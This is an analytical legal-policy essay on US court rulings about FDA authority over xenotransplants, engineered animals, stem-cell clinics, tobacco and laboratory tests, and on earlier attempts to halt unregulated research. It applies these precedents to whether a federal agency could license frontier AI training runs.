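In November 2000, the Campaign for Responsible Transplantation, a non-profit organisation concerned about infection, sued the FDA under the Freedom of Information Act. The group wanted all of the agency's records on xenotransplant trials and did not challenge its power to regulate them. It had requested the records in March, when the FDA had already allowed more than 30 applications to proceed, but had received no substantive answer. Six biotechnology companies joined the case because they feared the request might cover their applications.

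The documents at issue ran to about 240,000 pages. The FDA said it would need two years just to list what it was withholding, so the judge let it prepare a sample list for a single application. In *Campaign for Responsible Transplantation v. United States Food & Drug Administration*, Urbina (2002) complained that the first sample list used the label "Internal Memo RE: Xeno" for papers on quite different subjects, and ordered the agency to try again.

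The group narrowed its request to records that the FDA had written about 19 applications involving pigs or primates. The agency released hundreds of documents in 2001 and about a thousand more records, some only in part, after the 2002 ruling. In 2004 the judge let it withhold the papers still in dispute, on the grounds that they contained trade secrets or internal deliberations. But he ordered it to release the same kinds of records for the other 18 applications as it had already released for the one used as a sample.

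The two sides then argued about legal fees, which Urbina (2009) awarded to the group. The group said that the records revealed "numerous side-effects and tumors" in patients. The FDA objected that the group had not won any of the contested documents. Both claims could be true, because the documents that counted in the group's favour were ones the FDA had conceded it could not withhold.

None of these rulings decided whether the FDA had authority over xenotransplantation. Edwards (2007), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington when it considered the fees, noted only that "It is not disputed that FDA has authority" under several statutes. Because the parties agreed on this point, the sentence would carry little weight as precedent if someone later disputed it. The group had no reason to do so. According to the FDA, the group wanted a total ban on xenotransplantation, and a ruling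 that the agency had no jurisdiction would have made the experiments easier to carry out.

### Altered DNA as an animal drug

The FDA also claimed authority over the animals. In guidance completed in January 2009 after public comment, it said that DNA inserted into an animal's genome is a drug if someone intends it to change the animal's body. The developer would need approval for a "new animal drug", and the agency's authority would extend to every descendant that inherited the change.

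The FDA's first approval of an engineered animal was for a goat that produces an anticoagulant in its milk, which a company makes into medicine for people. In such cases, the FDA regulates first the DNA in the animal and then the medicine. It chose not to regulate an aquarium fish engineered to glow.

In November 2015 the FDA approved its first genetically engineered animal for food, a salmon made by the company AquaBounty. The fish carried genetic material from two other species and reached full size in about half the usual time. To prevent escapes and interbreeding, the FDA restricted the fish to contained freshwater tanks in approved facilities.

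Environmental and fishing groups sued, and in *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Hahn* (2019) the US District Court for the Northern District of California upheld the FDA's reading. Judge Vince Chhabria relied on the half of the drug definition that covers articles meant to change the body, which applies to animals as well as people. He reasoned that an article is just a particular thing, and that the inserted DNA is an identifiable thing intended to make a salmon grow faster. Congress deliberately wrote a broad definition in 1938, although it could not have foreseen engineered fish.

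The groups objected that nobody would ordinarily call a gene a drug, and that a definition this broad would also cover bicycles. Chhabria answered that the statutory definition overrides ordinary usage, and that the rest of the statute shows why exercise bikes fall outside it. The second answer is less convincing because it depends on what Congress wanted the FDA to worry about, which is harder to determine than the meaning of the plain text he otherwise relied on.

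They also argued that the FDA was really regulating fish, since most of its conditions were about where the salmon could live. Chhabria compared the salmon to patients who take a drug that makes them temporarily contagious. The FDA might require such patients to quarantine, but that would not mean it was treating them as drugs.

The judge was clearly worried about what would happen if the groups won. He asked them which agency could regulate engineered animals if the FDA could not, and they "offered no meaningful answer." Some of them had earlier urged the FDA to assert this authority. He wrote that the FDA's claim was valid even without considering the "regulatory void" that a ruling against it would leave, though the void probably helped the agency's case.

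The decision predates *Loper Bright* but does not depend on the deference that *Loper Bright* abolished. Chhabria left open whether the FDA's guidance deserved deference, though he thought it probably did not, and held that the government had "the best interpretation of the statute." A judge today would ask much the same question about which interpretation is best. Because the ruling came from a single trial judge, other courts are free to disagree.

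The ruling also lends some support to the FDA's position on cloning. Javitt and Hudson had argued that the regulated product in cloning was the transferred genetic material rather than the embryo. Chhabria accepted a similar distinction for salmon. He also accepted that an article can be a drug because of its effect on an animal that does not yet exist when the scientist assembles the DNA, and he remarked that the groups' arguments would apply equally to gene editing in humans. A court would still have to decide whether a whole nucleus is an "article" in the same sense, and whether Congress meant to give the FDA control over human reproduction.

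Chhabria refused to review the 2009 guidance itself, since it did not require the groups to do anything. But the salmon approval was a final decision, so the groups could challenge it and he could rule on the legal theory behind it. Opponents of the cloning claim have had no comparable decision to challenge.

The FDA won on jurisdiction, but that did not settle what it could take into account. The government argued that a "safe" animal drug is one that is safe for the animal and for people who eat it, and that the drug law does not allow refusal on the ground of environmental harm. Chhabria put off the question, but he noted that this reading might leave the agency unable to keep the salmon out of ocean pens. In November 2020 he ruled that the FDA had not properly studied what would happen if the fish escaped and established themselves in the wild. He left the approval in force while the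 agency did more work.

### Pig kidneys

Both of the FDA's claims apply to the pigs that companies now breed as organ donors. The agency treats the changes to a pig's DNA as an animal drug and the kidney transplanted into a patient as a biological product.

The FDA first let surgeons transplant organs from engineered pigs into a few very ill patients, case by case, under its compassionate use rules. In February 2025 the biotechnology company United Therapeutics announced that the agency had cleared a formal trial of kidneys from pigs with ten genetic changes. The trial was to begin with six patients and expand to as many as 50. Surgeons at NYU Langone Health in New York performed the trial's first transplant later that year. In September 2025 the FDA cleared a pig kidney trial by a competitor, eGenesis.

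These clearances permit only testing. To sell the kidneys, either company would need a separate licence based on the trial results. United Therapeutics designed its trial to support a licence application.

### Why the claim settled

Animal organs fit the statute's wording better than cloned embryos do, which must explain part of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because the animal-drug theory was a strained reading of the law and still became routine.

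The published guidelines probably mattered less than they appear to. Critics could comment on them and companies could see what to expect, whereas the FDA announced its cloning policy on the radio and in letters. But researchers were already filing investigational new drug applications in 1995, before the first draft came out, and the hold on pig-tissue trials took effect more than three years before the final version.

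The developers' interests seem more important. Companies hoped to sell these products and needed approval to do so lawfully, so they had reason to deal with the FDA early. They asked for national oversight, and when they went to court, it was to protect the secrets in their applications. By contrast, a company that trains an AI model for its own use can benefit from the work without seeking approval to sell anything.

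The FDA also allowed trials fairly often. A company with a trial under way has something to lose by challenging the agency's authority, and even when the FDA imposed the 1997 hold, it listed the steps for lifting it. The 1999 primate guidance was closer to the cloning letters, since the FDA told researchers not to apply until the science improved but didn't say when that would be. No court appears to have ruled on that guidance either.

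## How courts have judged claims over new technologies

Courts have decided whether the FDA's statutes cover stem-cell treatments, tobacco, e-cigarettes and laboratory tests. The FDA won the stem-cell cases, each of which involved a single business or a small network of clinics. It lost the cases over the other three, where much more commerce was at stake. No court has ruled on whether the FDA can regulate human cloning, and hardly anyone disputed its authority over animal-to-human transplants.

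### Cells processed in a clinic

A clinic in Colorado sold injections for arthritis, fractures that had failed to heal and other orthopaedic problems. Its staff took bone marrow or joint fluid from a patient, isolated the stem cells and grew them in a laboratory. They added an antibiotic, doxycycline, to prevent contamination, and doctors injected the mixture back into the patient. The government sued in 2010, and in *United States v. Regenerative Sciences, LLC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a permanent injunction against the clinic.

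The doctors argued that they were performing a medical procedure, which is a matter for the states. The court answered that the FDA was objecting to the mixture, not to how doctors injected it. The mixture met the statutory definition of a drug because it was an article intended to treat disease and affect the body. The judges also pointed out that the drug statute exempts doctors from a few specific requirements when they make drugs for their own patients. Congress would not have needed those exemptions if the statute didn't otherwise apply to doctors.

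The clinic also argued that everything happened inside Colorado. The court rejected this argument because the doxycycline had moved in interstate commerce, and one such ingredient is enough. It added that Congress may regulate purely local activities if, taken together, they substantially affect a national market. The Supreme Court had already upheld federal limits on home-grown marijuana and on wheat a farmer grew for his own farm.

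A Florida company, US Stem Cell Clinic, used fat instead of marrow. It removed fat from a patient, isolated the part containing stem cells and injected that part back. The company marketed this as a treatment for conditions ranging from diabetes to osteoarthritis, according to Igra and Marden's *United States v. U.S. Stem Cell Clinic, LLC*. Several patients went blind before the FDA effectively shut the clinic down, Bloomberg Law reported in *Stem Cell Clinic Loses Appeal to Run Without FDA Oversight* (2021). The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, ruled for the FDA. The appeal was mainly about exceptions in the FDA's own tissue rules, one of which exempts cells that a surgeon removes and returns in the "same surgical procedure". The clinic's treatment did not qualify, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *United States v. US Stem Cell Clinic, LLC* (2021).

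Two doctors in California ran a larger business of the same kind. They had treated thousands of patients, typically charging $8,900 per treatment, and advertised help with dozens of conditions, including Alzheimer's disease and cancer. A trial judge sided with them in 2022, reasoning that they were practising medicine rather than making drugs. Gonzalez (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Upholds FDA’s Authority to Regulate Stem Cell Clinic Treatments*, called that decision a "notable outlier". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed it in *United States v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc* (2024).

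By then the doctors barely disputed that their mixture met the literal definition of a drug. They argued instead that the definition was too broad to take literally, because it would require a surgeon performing a vein graft to stop and put a drug label on the vein. The judges replied that extreme hypotheticals were no reason to narrow the law, and that the FDA could adjust its requirements for unusual products. They relied on a 1969 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Congress meant the definition to be as broad as its literal words.

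The doctors also argued that the exception for a single surgical procedure applied because the cells they put back were the same cells they had taken out. The court instead compared everything they removed with everything they returned. They had removed fat and returned a concentrate of cells, so the exception did not apply. Judge Michelle Friedland found the exception ambiguous and would have deferred to the FDA's reading of it. Courts may still defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulation, though they no longer defer to its reading of a statute.

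### Tobacco and e-cigarettes

In 1996 the FDA applied the drug definition to cigarettes. It declared nicotine a drug, because manufacturers intended it to affect the body, and cigarettes a device for delivering it. On that basis it restricted sales and advertising to young people. The definition's literal wording fits nicotine at least as well as it fits stem cells, but in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim of authority by five votes to four.

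The majority looked beyond the definition to the rest of the law. As the Ninth Circuit explained the decision, the drug statute requires the FDA to weigh a product's therapeutic benefits against its risks. Tobacco has no safe therapeutic use, so the agency would have had to ban it. But Congress had passed several laws about tobacco on the assumption that companies would go on selling it. The FDA had also said for decades that it had no jurisdiction over tobacco, which counted against it. The dissenters thought that the statute's plain words and its purpose of protecting health should have settled the case.

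E-cigarettes reached the United States a few years later, and the FDA stopped shipments at the border as unapproved combinations of drugs and devices. The importer Sottera challenged this. The agency argued that the tobacco decision protected only the kinds of product that Congress had in mind when it passed its older tobacco laws. In *Sottera, Inc. v. FDA* (2010), the appeals court in Washington disagreed and held that the FDA could treat a product made from tobacco as a drug only if the seller made therapeutic claims for it, such as that it helped people quit smoking. Without such claims, the agency had to regulate the product under a tobacco law that Congress had passed in 2009.

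The court assigned e-cigarettes to the category that Congress had already dealt with, along with the limits that came with it, so their absence from the older laws did not help the FDA. An AI developer could use the same reasoning if Congress passed a weak law on frontier models. That law would make it harder for an agency to claim stronger powers under an older one.

### Laboratory tests

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs and carries out itself, such as a genetic test on a tumour sample. The FDA had said since the 1990s that these tests were medical devices, but it mostly did not regulate them. In May 2024 it published a final rule to start doing so. Two laboratory associations sued, and in March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of a federal trial court in Texas struck the rule down. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug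 Administration*, called the regulation of these tests one of the most contested issues in food and drug law for decades.

The statute defines a device by a list that includes an instrument, apparatus, implement or machine and ends with "other similar or related article". Jordan read the list as covering physical objects. The instruments and chemicals a laboratory buys are devices, but he considered the test a professional service that trained people perform with them. He also noted that Congress had passed a separate law on laboratories in 1988 and put another agency in charge of it. According to Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025), the decision was among the first on an FDA rule since courts stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of statutes. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording of its regulations.

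| Technology | Court and year | FDA's statutory hook | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells grown from marrow or joint fluid | D.C. Circuit, 2014 | "Drug" and "biological product" | FDA won | The mixture is an article, even if a doctor makes it |
| Stem cells from fat (Florida) | Eleventh Circuit, 2021 | "Drug" and "biological product" | FDA won | The treatment fell outside the exceptions in FDA rules |
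| Stem cells from fat (California) | Ninth Circuit, 2024 | "Drug" | FDA won | The literal definition applies |
| Cigarettes | Supreme Court, 2000 | "Drug" and "device" | FDA lost | Other laws assumed that tobacco would stay on sale |
| E-cigarettes | D.C. Circuit, 2010 | "Drug" and "device" | FDA lost | The 2009 tobacco law applies unless the seller makes therapeutic claims |
| Laboratory-developed tests | Federal trial court in Texas, 2025 | "Device" | FDA lost | A test is a service, and a different law covers laboratories |

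### Products and services

At both the stem-cell clinics and the laboratories, trained staff took material from a patient and processed it on site with purchased equipment. The clinics then put a substance into the patient's body, whereas the laboratories sent the doctor a result. The courts treated the substance as a product and the result as part of a service.

This distinction is less clear than it sounds. The 1969 decision that the California judges relied on was about small paper discs containing antibiotics, which laboratory workers place on a sample of a patient's bacteria to find out which antibiotic will work. The discs never go into a patient and produce only information, yet the Supreme Court held that they were drugs. They differed from a laboratory's own test because a company manufactured them and shipped them to others. In the Texas case, the FDA argued that a laboratory which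 designs a test and assembles the parts is manufacturing too. It also argued that a wrong result poses the same risk to patients whether or not the test was sold as a kit. That argument is reasonable as a matter of safety, but the judge thought it could not extend a list of objects to cover what people do with them.

Professional status matters much less. The clinics lost even though doctors ran them, and the laboratories won because of what the statute lists, not because Congress exempts scientists. An agency with authority over a product can also regulate much of how it is made. Under the drug statute, for example, a drug counts as "adulterated" if its maker does not follow good manufacturing practice, even when nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

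### Which side a training run falls on

A training run looks more like the laboratory's test, because the company's engineers perform a computation on machines they already have. The chips are goods, but using them is an activity, and nobody outside the company receives anything during the run. A statute that regulates "articles", "devices" or "products" doesn't obviously cover that activity.

The argument for the other side is that the weights are a file that can be copied, sold or stolen, so they come close to what the Ninth Circuit meant by "article", which was simply "a particular thing". Training would then be the manufacture of that article, much as growing cells in a dish was the manufacture of the Colorado mixture. Being software would not disqualify the file, because the FDA already regulates some medical software as a device. Congress also excluded certain kinds of software from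 the definition of a device in 2016, which it would not have needed to do if software could never be one.

This argument is stronger than it first appears, but it applies to training only indirectly. Product laws usually apply because somebody intends to supply the product. The provision that the government used against the clinics covers drugs "held for sale", and courts have stretched that phrase to include doctors who charge patients for treatment. They would have to stretch it much further to cover a model that only the developer's own staff will ever use. A company that planned to sell its model would be easier to control. The agency could refuse to approve any model whose developer had not kept certain records or run certain tests during training, so the developer would have to comply from the start. The company in Texas could ignore these requirements because it trains its model purely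 for internal use.

The clinics' case removes one possible objection, that a run inside a single building in Texas is too local for Congress to regulate. Congress can regulate wheat that a farmer feeds to his own animals, so it can almost certainly regulate a computation that uses tens of thousands of chips and affects a national market, but it has not yet done so.

### The end of deference

For forty years, agencies had a considerable advantage in court when a statute was unclear. Under *Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a judge first asked whether Congress had settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if the judge would have read the law differently.

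The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether fishing companies had to pay for the government observers on their boats. It held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's view may still persuade them, particularly if it draws on technical expertise or the agency has held it consistently since the law was new. Congress can also explicitly give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set "reasonable" limits, and judges check that the agency has stayed within that grant.

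The end of *Chevron* deference makes little difference to most of the six FDA cases. The D.C. Circuit relied on the plain words of the statutes in 2014, ten years before *Loper Bright*, and stressed that it had decided a dispute over the clinic's processing on the evidence rather than simply deferring to the FDA. The FDA's claim over tobacco failed even under *Chevron*. Only the ruling on laboratory tests might have gone the other way under *Chevron*, because a judge who had to accept any reasonable reading of "device" would have found it harder to reject the FDA's.

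The loss of deference could matter more for AI. An agency that wants to regulate a new technology under an old law will rarely have the clearest reading of that law, and it will not have held that reading for long. Under *Chevron*, a reasonable reading could have been enough.

### Major questions

The major questions doctrine can defeat an agency even when it has a good argument from the statute's text. The doctrine grew partly out of the tobacco case, where the Supreme Court doubted that Congress would have left a decision of such "economic and political significance" to the FDA so indirectly. The Court first used the name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). A statute let the Environmental Protection Agency base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", which the agency interpreted to include shifting electricity production across the country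 from coal to cleaner sources. The Court said that a power of that size required clear authorisation from Congress, and that the phrase did not provide it.

The justices used similar reasoning to block three pandemic measures: a national pause on evictions, a vaccine-or-testing rule for 84 million workers, and a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt. In each case the government could point to general statutory language that might have covered the measure.

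In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court considered whether the doctrine also limits the president's emergency powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president "regulate" imports in a declared emergency that originates largely abroad. President Trump had used it to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners, and much higher ones on goods from China. The Court held, six to three, that the act does not authorise tariffs.

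The six justices in the majority agreed that a power to "regulate" does not normally include a power to tax, and that Congress names tariffs or duties when it wants to allow them. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought it unnecessary because ordinary interpretation gave the same answer. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) observed that the majority "fractured sharply" on this point.

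The doctrine has more than three supporters on the Court. Justice Kavanaugh, whose dissent Justices Thomas and Alito joined, described himself as a strong proponent of it, but thought that Congress had clearly authorised the tariffs and that the doctrine did not belong in foreign affairs in any case. Neither point would arise in the same way with a purely domestic rule, so six justices might well apply the doctrine to one. They do not all understand the doctrine in quite the same way, since Barrett treats it as part of reading a statute with common sense.

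### A rule that licenses training

Suppose a 1970s statute lets a federal agency require approval for the manufacture of dangerous "products". The agency issues a rule declaring that model weights are a product and that training is their manufacture. Under the rule, nobody may start a training run of more than 10^26 operations without a licence.

A judge would begin with the ordinary meaning of the statute. The agency has a reasonable argument that model weights are a product. The rest of the law is harder for the agency because it probably refers to consumers, sale or distribution. If those provisions show that Congress was concerned with goods that reach the public, the rule could fail for models that the developer keeps to itself, and the judge would not need to invoke the major questions doctrine.

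If the rule survived that, the developer would argue that licensing the most advanced work in a major industry is a major question. The government would reply that only a handful of companies train models of this size. That reply has some support in the California stem-cell case, where the Ninth Circuit found nothing of extreme national significance in regulating a treatment that clinics sold. But the developer has the better comparison in the power-plant case, which involved billions in compliance costs. Stopping a frontier developer from training new models could easily cost as much. The political importance would be even harder to deny while Congress was debating whether to create such licences itself.

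Kavanaugh's dissent in the tariff case lists four considerations that the Supreme Court has used to decide whether authorisation is clear enough. The imagined rule does badly on two of them. It uses an old statute for a purpose that nobody would have foreseen when Congress passed it, and no federal agency has interpreted such a law this way before. The third consideration is whether the subject suits the agency's mission and expertise, which depends on who issues the rule. An agency that tests household products would have more trouble than one that already employs specialists in computing and national security. The government's best point is on the fourth, whether the agency relies on an obscure part of the statute, because "product" would be the central term of the whole law.

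The developer would also cite the bills in Congress. The Court is more sceptical when an agency claims a power that Congress has "conspicuously and repeatedly declined" to grant. Pending bills are weaker evidence than failed ones, but they suggest that many legislators think the power does not yet exist.

The rule would probably lose in court. A narrower rule, such as a requirement to keep safety records for models that a company intends to sell, would have a better chance. A judge reviewing an order to halt one company's training run would have to consider that the same reading of the statute would let the agency halt any company's run, even though the order itself might look modest beside a national licensing system.

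### Broad words and new things

The agency's strongest reply is that legislators use general words because they cannot predict what people will invent. The judge in the engineered-salmon case accepted this argument for a drug definition written in 1938. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), when it held that greenhouse gases were "air pollutants" under a law written with little thought to climate change. The Court distinguished the tobacco case, reasoning that limits on car emissions would not lead to a ban on cars.

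The number of people a rule covers does not by itself defeat a regulator's claim of authority either. In January 2022, on the same day it blocked the vaccine-or-testing rule for 84 million workers, the Court allowed a vaccine requirement for millions of health workers. The statute behind the health workers' rule did not mention vaccines, but it authorised safety conditions for facilities that receive federal health funding, and the majority thought that preventing infection in hospitals was a central purpose of such conditions. The workplace-safety agency's rule, by contrast, addressed a risk that workers also faced at home and at sporting events.

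This suggests that an agency would do better to extend an existing role to AI than to announce an entirely new one. In the Ninth Circuit's stem-cell case, for example, the judges noted that the FDA had been regulating cell therapies since at least 1993, and that Congress had later passed a law that took this for granted. An agency can build such a record by asserting authority early and using it regularly, but a first attempt to license AI training would have no comparable history.

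The tobacco case is also a warning to anyone who argues that frontier models are too dangerous to build. If an agency's statute allows it to approve only "safe" products, and the agency believes that no frontier model can be shown to be safe, the statute would require a ban. A judge would want to know whether Congress could have intended that. The developer's argument would be weaker than the tobacco companies' was, because Congress has not passed a series of laws that assume frontier training will continue, but the agency's lawyers would still find the question awkward.

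### National security

The government might prefer to defend a training licence as protection against foreign spies, cyberattacks or weapons. Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess officials about national security threats. Congress also tends to give the president wide discretion in foreign affairs, where events move quickly. In his dissent, Kavanaugh emphasised this history and noted that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign-affairs statute. He accepted that foreign-affairs measures often have large effects at home, but did not think those effects changed how courts should read the law.

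Roberts rejected any general exemption for emergencies, in a part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He was more careful about foreign affairs. He wrote that the Constitution gives the power to impose peacetime tariffs to Congress alone, so the president has no share of it. The answer could differ where the president has some constitutional power of his own, and Gorsuch's separate opinion went further in that direction. An order blocking foreign access to a model would therefore be easier to defend than the tariffs were. The decision also concerned taxing imports, and did not cast doubt on the words in IEEPA that let the president block or prohibit transactions with a foreign connection.

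A licence for domestic training would benefit less from its connection with foreign affairs, because the people and machines are in the United States and the connection is that a hostile state might steal the result or build something similar. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, although he argued that the army needed the steel. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and his role as commander in chief did not give him the power to order it without Congress.

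A court may defer to the government on facts without deferring on law. It might accept the government's word that a model could help someone attack a power grid and still find that the statute gives the agency no authority over training. In the tariff case, the Court ruled against the president on the meaning of the statute without examining whether the trade deficit or the drug trade was a real emergency. Roberts, in a passage that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, claimed "no special competence" in economics or foreign affairs.

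### What Congress did afterwards

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, nine years after the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had none. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act requires manufacturers to get the FDA's permission before selling new tobacco products. It also forbids the agency from banning all cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero, which avoids the conflict that led the Court to reject the FDA's original claim. The FDA gained firmer powers than it had asserted in 1996, but millions of people had started smoking in the meantime.

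The same act allowed the FDA to bring further tobacco products under the law by issuing a rule. After its earlier defeat over e-cigarettes, the agency issued such a rule for them in 2016. Some sellers then switched to synthetic nicotine, which does not come from tobacco, and argued that the law no longer applied to them. Congress extended the law to synthetic nicotine in 2022.

After the FDA won its first major stem-cell case, Congress built on the agency's position in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which created a faster review process for advanced regenerative therapies, including cell therapies. The Ninth Circuit treated this as a sign that Congress assumed the FDA already had authority over such therapies. An agency that wins in court can therefore have an easier time winning later cases, even if Congress never votes on the original claim.

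Laboratory tests followed neither pattern. Congress had spent years considering the VALID Act, a bill that would have given the FDA explicit authority over these tests, but had not passed it when the agency decided to regulate them through its own rule. After the rule failed, laboratories remained under the 1988 law, which requires checks on how well a laboratory works but not government approval of each new test.

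The tariff ruling left the president with other statutes that expressly mention duties. Kavanaugh thought they could support most of the tariffs the Court had struck down. The majority declined to speculate, but noted that those laws carry conditions, such as a prior investigation, a maximum rate or a time limit.

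## How governments have tried to halt research that no statute covers

Training a frontier model can also be seen as research, rather than as making a product or providing a service. Since the 1970s, American scientists and officials have tried to stop or slow work on gene splicing, cryptography and dangerous viruses, usually without a statute that let anyone order a private laboratory to stop. They relied on requests, grant conditions, a city ordinance and secrecy laws written for other purposes.

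### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One type gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not carry. The other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

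The letter had no legal force, but scientists appear to have followed it. The field was small, most of its members depended on public grants, and the pause was meant to be temporary. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most experiments with safeguards and keep holding off on others.

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines that prohibited certain experiments and set safety conditions for others. But the original guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), so a drug company spending its own money could ignore them.

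The government then looked for an existing law that would cover everyone else. Lawyers from the regulatory agencies examined the statutes on workplace safety, toxic substances and the transport of hazardous materials. They also considered the communicable-disease power that health officials later cited for animal-to-human transplants. In April 1977 the NIH's director, Fredrickson, told a Senate subcommittee that "no single legal authority or combination of authorities" would clearly cover all the research (Fredrickson 1977, *Summary Statement*). The interagency committee he chaired asked Congress for a new law to register projects and license laboratories.

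The committee wanted that law to cover any production or use of recombinant DNA, because it was hard to tell where research ended and pilot production began. Regulators of frontier AI would face the same difficulty with a model that its developer tests and uses at the same time.

The committee's candour about the limits of existing law proved a disadvantage, because Congress never passed a new one. One House bill, which Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes as an interim measure, would have applied the NIH's safety requirements to public and private work for two years. Opponents argued that scientists had exaggerated the hazards and that public health law already gave officials enough power. The first argument became more persuasive as experience with the technique grew. Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Two decades later, the FDA, which belonged to the same department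 as the NIH, took the opposite approach to cloning and claimed that existing law was enough.

In 1976, Harvard was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Without waiting for Congress to act, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted 5–4 that July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). The council later extended the moratorium to about seven months. The Harvard Crimson reported that a citizens' board then recommended allowing research that followed the NIH guidelines.

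In February 1977 the Cambridge city council voted unanimously for an ordinance that applied to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever funded it. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most hazardous experiments and created a local committee to review the rest. Violators could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

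The city could halt private research under its general authority to protect public health, which federal agencies lack, but the ordinance applied only within the city limits. During the moratorium, the Harvard biologist Tom Maniatis moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York, according to Gizmodo. A frontier developer that rents computing power could move a training run more easily than Maniatis could move a laboratory, though a company that owns its data centre would find it harder.

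### Cryptography

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He warned that publishing or presenting cryptography research could violate the law on arms exports, since foreigners would read the papers or attend the meetings. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, and the NSA denied prompting the letter.

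The letter frightened researchers and their universities for a few months. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology held back copies of a paper on RSA, a new method of encryption, while its lawyers considered the risk. At a conference that October, the Stanford researcher Martin Hellman presented papers for his students because the university's lawyers thought students would be more vulnerable in a prosecution. Nobody was prosecuted, and the work continued. In 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that using the export rules to license private researchers' ideas would violate the First Amendment.

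The government had a firmer legal basis for secrecy orders on inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes disclosure would harm national security. The order can cover an invention developed without government money, and violating it is a crime. In 1978 the patent office issued orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, for an encryption device, and to a group in Seattle for a voice scrambler. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government withdrew them within months.

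These orders could bind private researchers, but only those who applied for patents, and they restricted disclosure rather than research. An AI company that treats its training methods as trade secrets doesn't file patent applications for them, so the patent office has nothing to review, and the company already withholds the information an order would keep secret.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried negotiation. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, agreed on a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes or delay. If an author objected, an advisory committee would give its opinion, but the author could still publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

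Researchers did send papers, but participation was voluntary. One person who didn't cooperate could also defeat a request. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish an encryption paper by its employee Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but the activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

### Risky virus research

In 2011 two research teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the teams' papers, though it had no power to make them. Leading flu researchers voluntarily stopped similar experiments for about a year. The board changed its mind about the papers, and they were published in 2012.

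The government used its funding more directly in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily transmitted through the air among mammals. It also asked researchers with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 NIH projects, but the agency later exempted 10. In December 2017 the NIH ended the pause and began reviewing such proposals case by case.

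President Trump's executive order of May 2025 was broader. It told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had a new policy, and to stop funding such work in China and other countries with inadequate oversight. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of studies.

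The order did not prohibit any research that lacked federal funding. It instructed the White House science office to devise a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" that work, and to propose legislation for any gaps in its authority. The government had still not settled how to regulate privately funded biology almost fifty years after Fredrickson's committee.

Penalties tied to grants influence a university because it may have hundreds of other projects that depend on federal money. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. They also sell to the government, so officials could attach conditions to those contracts, but a company could give up the contracts and keep training models.

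### The NSA's request to AI companies

By late 2026 the NSA was again worried about civilian cryptography, and this time it wanted the research itself to stop. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the companies had told the government. On 3 December The New York Times reported that both companies had paused cryptography research at the NSA's behest.

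Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, added Google to the list. The sources said Google had nearly stopped such work in November, and one said Anthropic had paused in October. But VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

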